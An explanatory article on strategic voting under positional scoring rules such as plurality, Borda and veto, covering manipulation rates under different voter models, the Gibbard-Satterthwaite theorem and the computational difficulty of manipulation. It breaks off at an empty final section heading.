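# How often untruthful voting pays under positional scoring rules

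## What is a scoring rule, and when does an untruthful ballot pay?

A positional scoring rule chooses one winner from ballots on which each voter ranks all the candidates. Each ballot gives every candidate a number of points that depends only on the candidate's place on that ballot, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality, the ordinary election in which the candidate with the most first places wins, is a positional scoring rule. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, is another, and its points drop by the same amount with each place down the ballot.

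Under these rules, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a ranking that isn't her true one. Borda knew this and replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men". The French Academy of Sciences tried his method but dropped it, partly because its members had learned to exploit it. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under every rule outside a few unacceptable kinds. Their theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and any answer depends on what we count and which elections we assume.

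### Score vectors

A rule's score vector lists the points for first place, second place and so on. Subtracting the same number from every place lowers each candidate's total by the same amount, and dividing every place by the same positive number shrinks all the totals in proportion, so neither changes the winner. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2020), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, use this to write any three-candidate rule as (1, λ, 0), where λ is the number of points for second place: 0 for plurality, one half for Borda and 1 for veto. The same scaling, with 1 for first place and 0 for last, works for any number of candidates.

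With four candidates the main rules have these vectors:

- plurality: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- 2-approval: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- veto: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- Borda: (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0)

k-approval gives one point to each of a ballot's top k candidates, so plurality is 1-approval and, with four candidates, veto is 3-approval. Veto is so named because a ballot in effect only withholds a point from its last-ranked candidate. Many papers call it anti-plurality.

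The choice of vector can determine which candidate wins. Suppose seven voters rank the candidates w, x, y and z from best to worst. Two voters rank them wzyx, two rank them zxyw, and the other three rank them wxyz, xyzw and yxzw respectively. A full list of the voters' rankings is called a profile.

| Candidate | Plurality | 2-approval | Veto | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
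| x | 1 | **5** | 5 | 3⅔ |
| y | 1 | 2 | **7** | 3⅓ |
| z | 2 | 4 | 6 | **4** |

The four rules elect four different candidates from the same ballots. Candidate w has the most first places and the most last places. No voter ranks y last, but only one ranks y first.

### Profitable manipulation

Under Borda, z wins with 4 points to 3⅔ for x. If the voter who holds yxzw submits xywz instead, x rises to 4 and z falls to 3⅔, so her second choice wins instead of her third. A profitable manipulation is an untruthful ballot, or a set of them, that elects someone whom everyone casting it truly ranks above the winner under truthful voting. The word "manipulation" implies no blame here, and Conitzer and Walsh explicitly use it as a technical term in their handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

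In individual manipulation, one voter acts alone. Coalitional manipulation allows a group of any size, provided that every member gains. For example, under plurality on the same seven ballots, w leads z by three votes to two, and the voters who hold xyzw and yxzw both rank w last. If one of them switches to z, w and z tie 3–3. If both switch, z wins outright and both are better off.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) defines a profile as coalitionally manipulable if some other profile has a different winner and every voter who changed ballots to reach it prefers that winner. These voters need not vote alike, and sometimes they can succeed only by voting differently. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, gives an example with the unscaled vector (7, 6, 0) and candidates p, q and r. Three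 voters hold prq and five hold qpr, so p wins with 51 points to 35 for q. The five already give q the maximum, so they can only choose whether to give their 6-point second places to p or r. If three or more of them rank p second, p gets at least 39 points; otherwise, r gets at least 36. Either way, q loses. With four times as many voters in the same proportions, the twenty supporters of q can succeed: nine rank p second, eleven rank r second, and q wins with 140 points to 138 for each rival.

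To find out whether any group can manipulate a given profile, it is enough to check one group for each losing candidate, which means three checks with four candidates. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy point out that a coalition forms around the candidate it wants to elect, so the group to check is everyone who prefers that candidate to the winner. If these voters can elect the candidate together, the profile can be manipulated. Smaller groups need no separate check, because members whose help is not needed can vote truthfully.

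### What the usual count takes for granted

Most papers assume that the manipulators know every other ballot, that everyone else votes truthfully, and that a fixed order of the candidates, often alphabetical, breaks ties.

Nobody in a large election knows the other ballots in advance, so a manipulation in this sense is an opportunity that voters can identify in hindsight. Durand (2026) interprets it in two ways. Before the vote, it measures how exposed a rule is to strategic voters. After the vote, it measures regret, because truthful voters can see from the published count that they would have done better by lying. Regret doesn't require knowing the ballots in advance, but the assumption that the other voters are truthful is harder to defend, since a group's opponents may be tempted to lie too.

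In small electorates, the tie-breaking rule can determine whether a voter gains by voting untruthfully. Conitzer and Walsh give an example with three voters under plurality: one ranks a first, one ranks b first, and the third ranks c first, b second and a last. If all three vote truthfully, the candidates tie and alphabetical tie-breaking elects a, the third voter's last choice. If she votes for b instead, b wins. She would have nothing to gain if the tie-breaking order favoured c. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, break ties by lot because a fixed order favours some candidates over others. Voters must then compare lotteries. They count a voter as better off only if, for every k, the new lottery is at least as likely as the old one to elect one of her k favourite candidates.

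### The manipulation rate

The manipulation rate is the share of profiles in which some voter can gain by voting untruthfully. With three voters and three candidates, it can be counted by hand. Each voter has one of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Under plurality, if two voters share a first choice, that candidate wins whatever the third does. Manipulation is therefore possible only in the 48 profiles where all three first choices differ. If ties are broken alphabetically, a wins all of these, and some voter can gain by lying unless the supporters of b and c both rank a second. That happens in 36 of the 48 profiles, so the manipulation rate is 36/216, or one in six.

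Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011), in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules*, report the same figure, 0.1667, and also give rates for when the tie stands and voters compare sets of winners. If voters judge a tied set by its worst member, all 48 profiles become manipulable and the rate rises to 0.2222. If they judge it by its best member, the rate is zero. For 2-approval, the same switch raises the rate from 0.11 to 0.61. Figures for a few voters therefore mean little without the tie convention. The convention matters much less for groups in large electorates, and Durand's (2026) theoretical results on coalitions under scoring rules hold under any tie-breaking method.

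Counting all 216 profiles equally was a choice of weights. Whether a single profile is manipulable depends on the profile and the rule, but a rate over many profiles also depends on how much each one counts. The weights can come from a set of real elections. Otherwise the researcher has to assume a probability distribution over profiles, a voter model, often called a "culture" in the literature. Veselova (2012), in *The Difference Between Manipulability Indexes in IC and IANC Models*, uses a toy case to show how much the weights can matter. Suppose ten profiles fall into four classes of equivalent profiles, with five, two, two and one members, and only the profiles in the class of five are manipulable. The rate is 0.5 if every profile counts equally and 0.25 if every class does.

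### Two standard voter models

Under Impartial Culture (IC), each voter draws a ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. With m candidates and n voters, all (m!)ⁿ profiles are therefore equally likely. The model goes back to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC), which dates from the 1970s, ignores who cast which ballot and makes every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings equally likely. Papers call such a division a voting situation. It is enough to determine the winner, because scoring rules also ignore voters' names. Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture*, therefore define the rate under IAC as the share of manipulable voting situations.

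The two definitions sound nearly alike. Two voters and three candidates are enough to separate them.

| | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely cases | 36 profiles | 21 divisions |
| Chance of one particular division with both voters on the same ranking | 1/36 | 1/21 |
| Chance of one particular division with the voters on two different rankings | 2/36 | 1/21 |
| Chance that the two voters agree | 6/36 = 1/6 | 6/21 = 2/7 |

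The two voters hold the same ranking in six of the 21 divisions and different rankings in the other fifteen. IC gives each of those fifteen double weight, because it can arise in two ways, depending on which voter holds which ranking. IAC weights all 21 equally, so the voters are more likely to agree than under IC.

An urn model gives the same result one voter at a time. The urn starts with one ball for each of the six rankings, each a different colour. The first voter draws a ball, and its colour is her ranking. Under IC she puts it back, and the second voter matches her with probability 1/6. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) describes the variant that produces IAC, in which she puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. Two of the seven balls now match her ranking, so the probability is 2/7. Each further voter does the same, so rankings that have already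 come up become more likely to come up again. With ten voters, the chance that all agree is about one in ten million under IC and about one in five hundred under IAC.

This difference affects the manipulation rate. Under plurality with two voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, a voter gains by lying only when their ranking is cab and the other voter ranks b first. Truthful votes make b the winner of a tie with c, so the cab voter does better by voting for a, which wins a tie with b. Two of the 21 divisions meet this condition. The rate is 4/36 (about 0.111) under IC and 2/21 (about 0.095) under IAC.

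The two models differ more as the electorate grows. Under IC, the law of large numbers pulls every ranking towards the same share. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, each ranking has about 16.7 per cent of the voters, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Under IAC, the shares don't even out in this way. *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) sets out the underlying result for urns: starting from one ball of each colour, the long-run shares are uniformly distributed over all possible combinations of shares. A given ranking's share still averages 16.7 per cent, but its standard deviation is 14 percentage points however many people vote. In a large electorate, the chance that more than half the voters hold the same ranking is 3 in 16 under IAC and practically zero under IC.

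In a plurality election with 10,000 voters, the gap between two given candidates has a standard deviation of about 80 votes under IC and about 3,100 under IAC. A bloc of 100 untruthful voters could therefore often change the result under IC but would rarely do so under IAC.

Neither model describes an actual electorate. IC treats the candidates as interchangeable, and as Laslier (2010) observes in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, knowing how some voters rank some of the candidates gives no information about other voters. The survey *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) reports that researchers commonly agree that IC does not generate realistic elections, yet 54.6 per cent of the papers it covers use IC. Researchers use IC largely because it is easy to simulate, while IAC turns many questions about probability into counting problems with exact formulas.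 Models in which voters lean towards a shared ranking, or in which preferences follow from positions on issues, are somewhat less convenient.

### Some voter, a given voter, and how much

Even with the rule and the voter model fixed, the frequency with which lying helps can be measured in several ways. The one-in-six figure for three voters under plurality is the chance that *some* voter can gain. The chance for one particular voter is smaller. She must hold bca or cba while the other two voters rank the two remaining candidates first, one each, which happens in 16 of the 216 profiles, or about 7 per cent. With n voters, the chance for some voter can be as much as n times the chance for a given voter, so in an electorate of thousands a rule can look very exposed on one measure and nearly safe on the other.

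Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011) add a finer measure, the share of a voter's possible false ballots that would help her. In the three-voter case, a voter who can benefit from lying has five false rankings to choose from. Two of them would help her, so a false ranking chosen at random usually would not.

None of these figures measures how much the voter gains. A ranking shows that she prefers c to a but not how strongly, so measuring the gain requires numerical values for the outcomes. Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, measure the gain using 160 election surveys covering some 220,000 voters. They compare plurality with instant-runoff voting, which is not a scoring rule but repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next remaining choices. When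 voters have precise beliefs about the outcome and the others vote sincerely, a larger proportion of voters can benefit from a strategic ballot under instant-runoff voting than under plurality. However, the average gain in expected utility is about five times as large under plurality.

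## Why can every scoring rule with three or more candidates be manipulated?

A voting rule is strategyproof if no single voter can ever gain by submitting an untruthful ballot. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks exactly one winner from every possible profile, and there are at least three candidates, each of whom wins in some profile. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that such a rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite always wins.

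The lecture notes *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) illustrate the problem with a simplified version of the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. Of every 100 voters, 49 rank Bush first, Gore second and Nader third. Another 40 rank Gore first, and half of them put Bush second and half Nader. The remaining 11 rank Nader first, Gore second and Bush third. Under plurality, Bush beats Gore 49–40. If the Nader supporters vote for Gore instead, Gore wins 51–49, which they all prefer. At least ten of them must switch to put Gore ahead, but the theorem guarantees that in some other profile a single voter can get a preferred result by voting untruthfully.

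### The theorem's conditions

Scoring rules with two or more voters meet all the conditions. A tie-breaking order leaves exactly one winner, and voters may submit any ranking. No voter is a dictator. Scoring rules ignore who cast which ballot, so if one voter's favourite always won, every other voter's would too, which is impossible when two voters have different favourites.

The remaining condition is that each candidate can win. A candidate usually wins if all the voters rank it first and disagree about the rest. Veto with few voters is an exception. If two voters choose among five candidates, they can withhold points from at most two, so one of the first three candidates in the tie-breaking order always wins. The theorem still applies because it needs only three possible winners.

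The theorem doesn't apply to elections with two candidates. Every scoring rule then has the vector (1, 0), which is majority voting, and the only untruthful ballot is the reversed one. That ballot moves a point from the voter's preferred candidate to the other, so it never helps the voter.

Endriss derives the theorem from a property called strong monotonicity. Suppose x wins, and some voters then change their ballots, but everyone who ranked x above a rival still does. A strongly monotonic rule still elects x. Muller and Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more candidates who can all win, only dictatorships have this property. Every strategyproof rule has it, because a rule without it lets some voter gain by lying. To see why, suppose x loses after changes of this kind. If the ballots change one at a time, some voter's change switches the winner from x to some y. If her new ballot ranks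 x above y, someone who truly holds that ranking gains by submitting the old ballot, which elects x. If her new ballot ranks y above x, her old one did too, so someone who truly holds the old ranking gains by submitting the new ballot, which elects y.

The Florida example shows how plurality violates strong monotonicity. Bush is last on the Nader supporters' ballots, so when they move Gore to the top, Bush doesn't fall behind anyone he was ahead of. Yet Bush no longer wins once ten of them do this.

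### Rules that allow ties

The theorem requires a single winner, but Endriss points out that no natural voting rule meets this requirement without a tie-breaking device. For example, when two voters disagree about two candidates, a rule that treats the voters alike and the candidates alike cannot choose between them. Some extensions of the theorem therefore allowed ties, but they assumed that all voters assign the same probabilities to the ways a tie might be resolved. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, proved a version with almost no limit on ties or on what voters believe about how they are resolved.

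Endriss states their theorem using two ways of comparing sets of tied winners. An optimist judges a set by the member she likes best, and a pessimist by the member she likes least. If a rule for three or more candidates makes each candidate the sole winner in some profile, and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, then the rule has a weak dictator, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

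Scoring rules treat voters alike, so if there were a weak dictator, every voter's favourite would always be among the winners. This is true of plurality with two voters, since their favourites either coincide or tie, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying. With three voters, a candidate with two first places wins alone and the third voter's favourite is left out, so somebody must be able to gain. In the three-voter count described earlier, no optimist can ever gain, but a pessimist can in 48 of the 216 profiles. Leaving ties unbroken therefore changes where voters can gain by lying, but does not remove every opportunity.

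### Sets of rankings on which lying never pays

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking. If some rankings never occur, a rule can be strategyproof without being a dictatorship. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, where the candidates are ordered from left to right and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, electing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof. A voter whose favourite is to the right of the winner changes nothing by claiming a favourite further right, and claiming one to the left of the winner can only move the winner away from her.

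Plurality can be manipulated even when preferences are single-peaked. The Florida profile is single-peaked, with Nader on the left, Gore in the middle and Bush on the right. The 50th and 51st voters from the left both favour Gore, so the median rule elects Gore. Plurality elects Bush, so the Nader supporters gain by lying and voting for Gore.

*Strategy-proofness of the plurality rule over restricted domains* (2009) shows that, when voters' rankings are restricted to a given set, plurality is strategyproof under every tie-breaking rule exactly when at most two candidates can ever win. With five or more voters, the same limit holds even if strategyproofness is required under just one tie-breaking rule. When every voter's favourite is one of the same two candidates, plurality is in effect a two-candidate election.

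The Borda count is strategyproof on some slightly more interesting sets of rankings. In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi studied sets in which every candidate comes first at least once. They proved that Borda is strategyproof on such a set under every tie-breaking order only if the set consists of one ranking and its cyclic permutations, which come from repeatedly moving the last candidate to the top. With four candidates, an example is abcd, dabc, cdab and bcda. In these rankings, a is either one place above b or three places below. A truthful voter who prefers a to b therefore gives a the largest lead over b that any permitted ballot can give, and the same is true of every other pair.

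These sets are very small: four of the 24 possible rankings with four candidates, and ten of about 3.6 million with ten. The same sets cause trouble for majority voting because they produce cycles in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The protection also requires restricting ballots, not just preferences. A voter whose true ranking is abcd could still gain by submitting acdb, so officials would have to reject every ballot outside the four allowed rankings.

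A fixed tie-breaking order makes Borda strategyproof on a few more sets of rankings. Barbie and colleagues show that it is strategyproof on abcd, badc, cdab and dcba if ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, although these rankings aren't cyclic permutations of one another. Larger sets also work if some candidates never come first. Voters can agree on the order of several groups of candidates while their rankings within each group follow a cycle. Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024) studied these sets in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* because, on them, the Borda order of two candidates never depends on where voters place a third. They found that the largest such sets are exponentially smaller than the set of single-peaked rankings. With nine candidates, the largest has 27 out of 362,880 possible rankings, while the single-peaked set has 256.

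Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *A Strategy-Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, consider only profiles in which one candidate has strictly more first places than any other. With at least four voters and four candidates, plurality is the only strategyproof rule on these profiles that isn't a dictatorship and allows every candidate to win. Plurality is strategyproof here because if candidate a leads candidate b by at least one vote, a voter who switches from a third candidate to b can produce a tie at best, and profiles with ties are excluded. So whenever a single voter can manipulate plurality, there is a tie for first place either before or after she lies.

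### A direct proof

A proof based on near-ties establishes the result for scoring rules without the general theorem, and also shows which untruthful ballots benefit the voter. Let wᵢ be the points a ballot gives to place i, with w₁ = 1 and wₘ = 0 for m candidates. Suppose the winner a is level with the runner-up b or barely ahead, and everyone else is far behind. A voter whose true ranking puts b in place i and a in place i+1 gives b wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁ more points than a if she votes truthfully, and 1 more point than a if she ranks b first and a last. Lying therefore shifts the gap between a and b by 1 − (wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁).

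Whether this shift is positive depends on the steps between consecutive places in the score vector. A vector with m places has m − 1 steps, none of them negative, which add up to 1. With two candidates, the only step is 1, so the truthful ballot already gives b the largest possible lead. With three or more candidates, at least one step is smaller than 1, and a voter who ranks b just above that step and a just below it can give b a bigger lead by lying. The smallest step is at most 1/(m − 1), so if that is the step between b and a, her lie helps b against a at least as much as m − 1 truthful ballots like hers would.

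| Rule, four candidates | Step from 1st to 2nd | Step from 2nd to 3rd | Step from 3rd to 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-approval | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

To complete the proof, we need a profile in which a and b have close scores and the other candidates are too far behind to win. We can build one as follows, calling whichever of the two comes first in the tie-breaking order a.

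1. Take two ballots that list the other candidates in the same order in places 3 to m. One ranks a first and b second, and the other ranks b first and a second. This balanced pair gives a and b equal scores.
2. Make m − 2 such pairs, moving the other candidates round by one place each time, so that each of them occupies each place from third to last equally often. One of those places earns nothing, and none earns more than second place. Over the whole set, a and b therefore finish at least one point ahead of every other candidate. Three copies of the set put them at least three points ahead.
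3. Add a voter who truly ranks b in place i and a in place i+1, where the step is smaller than 1. Add another voter with the same ranking except that a and b have swapped places.

The two extra ballots again give a and b equal scores and give nobody else more than two points. So a and b tie for first, and a wins the tie. If the voter who prefers b ranks b first and a last, b moves ahead of a. The other candidates still get at most two points from the extra ballots, so b wins outright. The lie also helps the voter if officials break ties by lot, because it raises b's chance of winning from one half to one.

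Adding more balanced pairs never helps the other candidates catch up, so the construction works for every even number of voters from 6(m − 2) + 2 upwards. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers the remaining cases. Manipulation is often possible with far fewer voters. Under Borda with three candidates, two voters with the rankings abc and bac produce a tie, which a wins on the tie-break. If the second voter submits bca instead, b wins with 1½ points to 1 for a.

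This argument proves that every scoring rule has manipulable profiles, but these could be near-ties that make up a tiny share of all profiles. Later quantitative versions of the theorem put lower bounds on that share.

### Who can gain when a narrowly leads b

The same calculation works for voters who rank other candidates between b and a. If b is in place i and a in some lower place j, ranking b first and a last shifts the gap by (1 − wᵢ) + wⱼ. The first term comes from raising b. The literature calls this compromising, which means ranking an acceptable candidate higher than one truly does. The second term comes from lowering a. This is called burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one truly does. A voter can't shift the gap further in b's favor if she already gives b a full point and a nothing.

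Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, prove that a group that wants to elect b can do no better than to have all its members rank b first. They also show that voters whose true ballots rank b directly above a are the most useful to the group, because for a given position of b, a voter can take more points away from a the higher a stands on the true ballot.

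Under plurality, a voter who prefers b to a can gain only by compromising, and only if her favourite is neither of them. Under Borda, she can gain unless she already ranks b first and a last. Under k-approval, she already does all she can if she approves b but not a. If she approves both, she can bury a by dropping it from her top k, and if she approves neither, she can compromise by moving b into it. Under veto, she can only bury a, since a voter who prefers b to a can't have b in last place.

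The table counts these voters' rankings for four candidates, where 12 of the 24 rankings place b above a.

| Rule | Rankings whose holders can gain | Shift in the gap from one lie |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6 | 1 |
| 2-approval | 4 | 1 |
| Veto | 6 | 1 |
| Borda | 10 | ⅔ or ⅓ |

Borda gives the most voters a reason to lie, but each of them moves the gap between a and b by less. A voter who ranks b and a next to each other shifts it by two thirds of a point, and one who ranks a single candidate between them shifts it by a third. So the number of voters who can gain doesn't by itself determine how easy a rule is to manipulate.

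Under veto, a voter who moves a to last place gives a point to the candidate she truly ranks last, and this limits what any group can achieve. Voters who prefer b to a already give b a point, so they cannot raise its score. Because the total number of points is fixed, b can finish first only if its truthful score is at least the average. In the earlier seven-voter example, the veto scores were 7 for y, 6 for z, 5 for x and 3 for w, an average of 5¼. No group can elect x, whose score is below the average. Candidate z is above it, and the two voters whose true ranking is zxyw can elect z by ranking y last.

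### A nine-voter Borda election

Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give an example of burying on its own. Nine voters choose among A1, A2 and A3 under Borda, scored here as 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Five voters rank them A1, A2, A3 and four rank them A2, A1, A3.

| Ballots submitted | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | **14** | 13 | 0 |
| One A2 supporter submits A2, A3, A1 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
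| Two do so | 12 | **13** | 2 |
| All four do so | 10 | **13** | 4 |

The A2 supporters already rank A2 first, so they can't raise its score. They can only lower A1's score by moving A1 below A3, which shifts one point per ballot from A1 to A3. If one voter does this, A1 and A2 tie, and if two do, A2 wins. The extra points for A3 are harmless as long as it remains far behind.

With the same nine rankings, A1 wins under plurality by five votes to four. No group can gain by voting untruthfully, because everyone who prefers A2 already votes for it and nobody prefers A3 to A1. Under veto, A1 and A2 tie with nine points each. If A1 wins the tie-break, a single A2 supporter can make A2 win by ranking A1 last. A profile can therefore be safe from manipulation by any group under one rule but open to manipulation by a single voter under another, so rules need to be compared over many profiles.

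### Finding one voter's best lie

A voter who knows all the other ballots still has to find a ballot that works, and with ten candidates there are about 3.6 million to choose from. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, showed that under plurality and Borda she need not search through them. Their greedy method puts a target candidate, one she would like to elect, in first place. It then fills the remaining places from the top down, each with any unplaced candidate that can go there without beating the target. If no such candidate exists for some place, no ballot can elect the target.

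The method fails to complete a ballot only if no ballot would elect the target. Suppose it has stopped partway, although some ballot P would elect the target. Let u be the unplaced candidate that P ranks highest. All the other unplaced candidates are below u on P, so u stands at least as high on P as the next free place on the unfinished ballot. That place therefore gives u no more points than P does, and on P those points weren't enough for u to beat the target. So the method could have put u in the free place and wouldn't have stopped. The argument works for any rule in which ranking a candidate above more rivals never lowers its score, which includes every scoring rule.

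To find her best lie, the voter runs the method for each candidate she prefers to the current winner, starting with her favourite, and stops at the first one she can make win. Suppose she is the voter who holds yxzw in the seven-voter Borda election, where the candidates on each ballot get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Without her ballot, z has 11 points, w and x have 9 each, and y has 7. Her favourite, y, can reach only 10, so it loses to z whatever she does. Her second choice, x, reaches 12 if she ranks it first. She can then put y second, w third and z last, which gives them totals of 9, 10 and 11, so x wins. This ballot, xywz, appeared earlier as a profitable lie, and she can't do better because y can't win.

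A voter acting alone under a scoring rule has at most m places to fill and at most m candidates to try at each, so the work of finding a successful ballot grows slowly with the size of the election. Bartholdi and colleagues contrast this with a tie-breaking method from chess tournaments, which counts the wins of the opponents a player has defeated. They proved that finding one voter's successful ballot under that method is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large instance.

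### Why groups have a harder problem under Borda

Several voters acting together have to coordinate how they rank the target's rivals. Suppose they all rank the target first. Each rival then has some slack, the number of points it can still receive without catching up with the target. On every ballot, any k rivals together receive at least the points for the k lowest places. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy proved that, for large electorates, the group succeeds exactly when every set of rivals has enough total slack to take these minimum points from all the group's ballots. For each k, it suffices to check the k rivals with the least slack, so an election with m candidates requires m − 1 comparisons.

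A small group can't divide its points so finely. Suppose that under Borda two voters have given 5 points to r, 4 to q, 3 to p and none to t. Two more voters want to elect t, and ties are broken in their favor. If the first uses the natural method of ranking t first and the others in reverse order of their scores, she submits tpqr. Now p, q and r each have 5 points and t has 3. Whatever the second voter does, t gets at most 6 points and some rival gets at least 7. If the two voters instead coordinate and submit tqpr and tprq, all four candidates finish with 6 points and t wins the tie.

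*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011), the source of this example, proves that the problem is NP-complete for Borda with just two manipulators. The proof starts from a number puzzle already known to be hard. Given a list of n target sums, the task is to write the numbers from 1 to n in two rows, each in some order, so that every column adds up to its target. The researchers construct an election in which each of n rivals can receive up to its target sum in points from the two manipulators without beating their candidate. The manipulators must rank their candidate first, a hopeless candidate second and the strongest rival last. The places in between are worth 1 to n points, so filling in the two ballots means solving the puzzle.

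The proof applies to the worst cases, which may be rare. Adding one more voter also removes much of the difficulty, because the earlier one-ballot-at-a-time recipe uses at most one manipulator more than the minimum. Davies and colleagues designed a better method, Average Fit. For each rival, it divides the remaining slack by the number of ballots that still have to give that rival points. It then gives the largest value that fits to the rival with the highest average, and at the end it rearranges the values into proper ballots. They tested it on random elections with 4 to 128 candidates. When all rankings were equally likely, it found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99 per cent of 32,502 elections, compared with 75 per cent for the earlier recipe. When voters tended to share rankings, it also succeeded in more than 99 per cent.

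When votes are weighted, as shareholders' votes are, manipulation is NP-complete even with a small, fixed number of candidates under every scoring rule except plurality, which gives the same points to every place below first. But for rules such as Borda that give more points to first place than to second, Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues describe a fast approximation algorithm in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*. For any fixed number of candidates, it finds ballots that come as close as desired to the best possible result for the manipulators' preferred candidate. If a successful manipulation exists, the algorithm finds one that works with the help of a single extra voter of small weight. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak defence against manipulation of scoring rules, and studies of how often manipulation is possible generally ignore it.

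## How often can a single voter gain?

Studies of individual manipulation usually report the manipulation rate for voters acting alone, a measure that Aleskerov and colleagues trace to a 1985 paper by Nitzan. Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, considered alternatives before settling on it. One was to permit only small lies, on the theory that other voters would notice a ballot far from someone's known views. This restriction doesn't distinguish between manipulable rules, because each of them has some profile in which a voter gains by swapping two neighbouring candidates.

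### Elections with a handful of voters

Kelly checked every profile under Borda, breaking ties alphabetically. With two voters and three candidates, some voter can gain in 14 of the 36 profiles (39 per cent). The rate falls to 51 in 216 (24 per cent) with three voters and three candidates, and rises to 348 in 576 (60 per cent) with two voters and four candidates. Voters can gain less often under plurality in these small elections. With two voters, the rate is 4 in 36 (11 per cent) for three candidates, as counted earlier, and 120 in 576 (21 per cent) for four.

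With two voters and three candidates, Borda is about as exposed to manipulation as a typical sensible rule, although many commentators had treated it as unusually easy to exploit. Kelly compared it with rules that he built by giving each of the 36 profiles a random winner, discarding dictatorships and rules under which some candidate could never win. Among 50,000 such rules, a voter could gain in 30.9 profiles on average, and only one rule did as well as Borda, under which a voter can gain in 14. But most random rules have other serious flaws. When Kelly required that a candidate never win if both voters prefer the same rival, the average fell to 16.5. He also drew 1,000 rules under which a winner who moves up on some ballots still wins, though he could not prove that his method sampled them evenly. Their average was 13.4, slightly better than Borda. Some rules have very few manipulable profiles,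 but they are undesirable for other reasons. Kelly's example for three voters is manipulable in only 5 of 216 profiles, but it elects the same voter's favourite almost every time.

Aleskerov and colleagues studied ten rules with three and four candidates under IC. Only plurality, 2-approval, veto and Borda are scoring rules in the sense used here, though they call all ten positional; the others include rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. For three, four and five voters, they checked every profile and every false ranking for each voter. For more voters, up to 100, they sampled profiles at random. They mostly let ties stand and compared sets of winners, but they also give figures for alphabetical tie-breaking. These match the figures Aleskerov and Kurbanov published in 1999 for the same scoring rules.

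The table combines their figures for alphabetical tie-breaking with exact rates from Pritchard and Wilson, who break ties at random. All the figures are for IC with three candidates, so 2-approval and veto are the same rule.

| Voters | Ties | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | alphabetical | 16.7% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| 3 | by lot | 0% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| 4 | alphabetical | 18.5% | 31.0% | 27.5% |
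| 4 | by lot | 33.3% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| 6 | by lot | 24.7% | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| 7 | by lot | 46.2% | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| 12 | by lot | 39.9% | 31.0% | 21.8% |
| 150 | by lot | 16.8% | 10.1% | 14.1% |

The rates for plurality and veto jump around because a few votes can split in only a few ways. Under plurality with six voters, a single voter can gain only when the first-place votes split 3–2–1 and the third candidate's lone supporter prefers the second candidate to the first. That split has a probability of 49 per cent, and the lone supporter has that preference half the time, which gives 24.7 per cent. With seven voters, someone can always gain after a 3–3–1 split, because the third candidate's lone supporter can break the tie. Someone can also gain in 15 out of 16 cases after a 3–2–2 split. Together these account for the 46.2 per cent.

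With three candidates, veto is less open to manipulation when the number of voters is a multiple of three. If six voters split their last places 2–2–2, all the candidates tie, and no voter can gain in Pritchard and Wilson's sense. If the split is 1–2–3, a supporter of the second candidate can put the leader last on her ballot, but this creates a three-way tie and gives her least favourite candidate a one-in-three chance of winning. These two splits cover 62 per cent of profiles. Aleskerov and colleagues found the same pattern in their sampled figures, repeating every three voters with three candidates and every four with four.

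For each electorate of 3 to 20 voters, they looked for the least manipulable of the ten rules under five ways of comparing tied sets. Plurality, 2-approval or veto was sometimes least manipulable with six voters or fewer, but never with more, and Borda never was. With more than six voters, the least manipulable rules were mostly ones that work in rounds, such as instant-runoff voting and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly drops the candidates with below-average Borda scores.

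### Why the rate falls in larger electorates

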